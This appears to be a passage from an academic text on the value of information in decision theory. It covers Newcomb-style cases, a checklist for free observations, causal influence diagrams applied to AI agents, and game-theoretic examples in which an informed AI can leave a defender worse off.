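The note is a problem for Conditionality even under causal decision theory. If a causal agent can make her choice depend on the note, the best of her four plans is to follow it, which is worth 0.9. But if her only options were the two boxes, choosing between them would be worth 1. She is therefore worse off with more options.

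The inequality in the proof still holds, since each box taken as a fixed act is worth only 0.5. The false assumption, as in Schwarz's reconstruction of Good's proof, is that choosing from a menu is worth no more than the best option on it.

She could avoid the loss by picking a box on impulse, arranging for a friend to take that box for her, and only then reading the note. If the psychologist's forecast covers impulsive picks, the box will contain the dollar. Reading the note will then neither harm nor help her.

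### What to check before looking

An agent who is offered free information can ask these questions in order:

1. Does looking change the states or the payoffs? If it does, she should count those effects as she would for any other act. She should hold the result fixed when she asks this. Pruss considers the simpler requirement that each bet have the same expected payoff whether or not she looks, and rejects it. Suppose a coin has already landed, and a bet on heads pays a dollar. Given that she makes the bet without looking, it is worth 50 cents. Given that she makes it after looking, it is worth almost a dollar, because she would make it only if she had seen heads. Looking has not changed the coin or the prize.

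2. Is the decision to look evidence about the states? An evidential agent should judge each option by her credences given that she chooses it. She should first take account of what she already knows about her motives, as the tired patient did. A causal agent should not count the news for or against looking, but she should work out how it will affect her later credences. Both should also ask whether someone has arranged the payoffs around the choice they would make without looking.

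3. Will her later choice match the plan she now prefers? She can write down what she would now want to do after each possible finding, and then predict what she will actually do. In Good's setting, the two always agree, apart from ties. Ye proves that the plan that is best beforehand recommends an act that will still be best after each lesson. They can disagree if looking is a symptom, if learning the state changes what her act indicates, or if she cares about risk in a way that violates the Independence axiom. They can also disagree if she may update badly, as in Neth's examples.

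4. If they do not match, can she fix the plan first or give it to a mechanism? A friend with firm instructions would do, or a machine that reads the result and places the bet. As with Finkelstein's coins, a causal agent should do this while she is still undecided about looking. If she cannot bind herself, she should value looking by what she will actually do afterwards, and decline if that is worse than choosing now.

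The landowner's oil test passes the first three checks, so she doesn't need the fourth. Finkelstein's bettor passes the first check. At the second, she finds that looking is a symptom, and at the third, that she will bet even after seeing tails. She should therefore look only if she can arrange the bet in advance.

### The value of an observation in an influence diagram

Designers of AI systems face the related question of what a system would gain by observing a particular variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer it using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, the utility it tries to maximize and other variables. Arrows represent causal influence, and an arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

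The agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would raise the highest expected utility any policy can achieve.

The graph alone can sometimes show that an observation would be worthless. To test this, add the arrow and look for paths from the variable to the utilities that the decision influences, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Treat the decision and everything else the agent observes as known. A path is blocked in either of these situations:

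- It passes through a known variable, and the arrows do not both point into that variable.
- It passes through a variable where both arrows point in, and neither that variable nor anything it influences is known.

If every path is blocked, the observation has no value. An invented extension of the oil example illustrates this, in which oil affects both the test reading and the payoff from drilling, and the condition of the instrument's battery affects only the reading.

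| New observation | Already observed | Can it have value? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing | Yes | The reading is evidence about the oil |
| Reading | Whether there is oil | No | The reading adds nothing once she knows about the oil |
| Battery | Nothing | No | The battery says nothing about the oil by itself |
| Battery | Reading | Yes | The battery helps her judge how far to trust the reading |

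Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is complete for a single decision, meaning that if at least one path is open, some set of probabilities and payoffs fits the graph and gives the observation positive value. The observation may still be worthless with the actual numbers, as the oil test was at 55 percent accuracy, and the graph cannot show how much it is worth. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends this work to a class of diagrams with more than one decision.

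One of the examples in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In this invented population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's grades, and gender has no effect on grades. The model can therefore make better predictions if it observes the high school, but not if it observes gender. Observing race adds nothing if the model already observes the school, but it becomes useful if the university removes the school from the model's inputs. The university might still not want the model to observe race, since the value of an observation is measured only by the model's objective.

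### Why one agent with a whole policy cannot lose

Adding an observation to one of these diagrams never lowers the best achievable expected utility, because the agent can ignore the new variable and still use any policy it had before. The proof of Conditionality uses the same argument, with constant plans in place of policies that ignore the variable.

Two features of the diagrams exclude the difficult cases. First, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, so there is no later self who might depart from the plan. This reasonably describes a system whose training settles how it will respond to each input, but it describes less well a system that decides afresh after each observation. Second, the probability of anything the decision doesn't influence is the same under every policy. The diagrams therefore can't represent a box whose contents are evidence of the agent's choice but not an effect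 of it. If we drew an arrow from the decision to the contents, the agent could not observe them before deciding, because that would create a loop in the graph.

Work from 2026 still relies on the single-agent result. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives it from the convexity of the value function, much as Ramsey did. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) uses a stronger theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that adding noise to an observation never makes it more valuable to a Bayesian agent in any decision problem. That theorem does not cover the evidential agent who prefers a blurred look into Newcomb's box to a clear one, because what she will see depends statistically on what she will choose.

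### When others respond to the policy

The argument from a larger set of policies also depends on the rest of the world staying the same when the agent gains an observation. Other agents may act differently. For example, Colin could have ignored what he learned about the state and played as before, but Rose expected him to use it and changed her own move.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives examples in which an AI's information harms the person it is meant to help. In one game between a defender and an attacker, the AI can privately tell the defender the true state. The defender's equilibrium payoff is 2 with the AI and 3 without it.

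In another game, the AI knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can reveal this publicly. If the defender is strong and the AI stays silent, the attacker will infer that the defender is weak and launch a major attack, reducing the defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The AI therefore cannot keep the defender's strength secret without causing harm, even if everyone would have expected a better result had the AI known nothing.

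Better memory can have a similar effect. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a two-player game in which the players get 2 and 1 in the only equilibrium under causal decision theory. One player can forget what it previously knew or did. Giving that player perfect recall can reduce both payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of their original values, depending on the game's other payoffs.

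Some kinds of learning keep their value in games. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* studies agents who refine their values, that is, work out in more detail what they care about. It finds that this learning has positive expected value at equilibrium, even in games that start out zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

In the games with an informed AI, the remedy is again a binding plan. If the AI commits in advance to communicating nothing informative, the players can reach the same outcome as they would without the AI. But the attacker has to know about the commitment, because otherwise it would still take silence as a sign of weakness.
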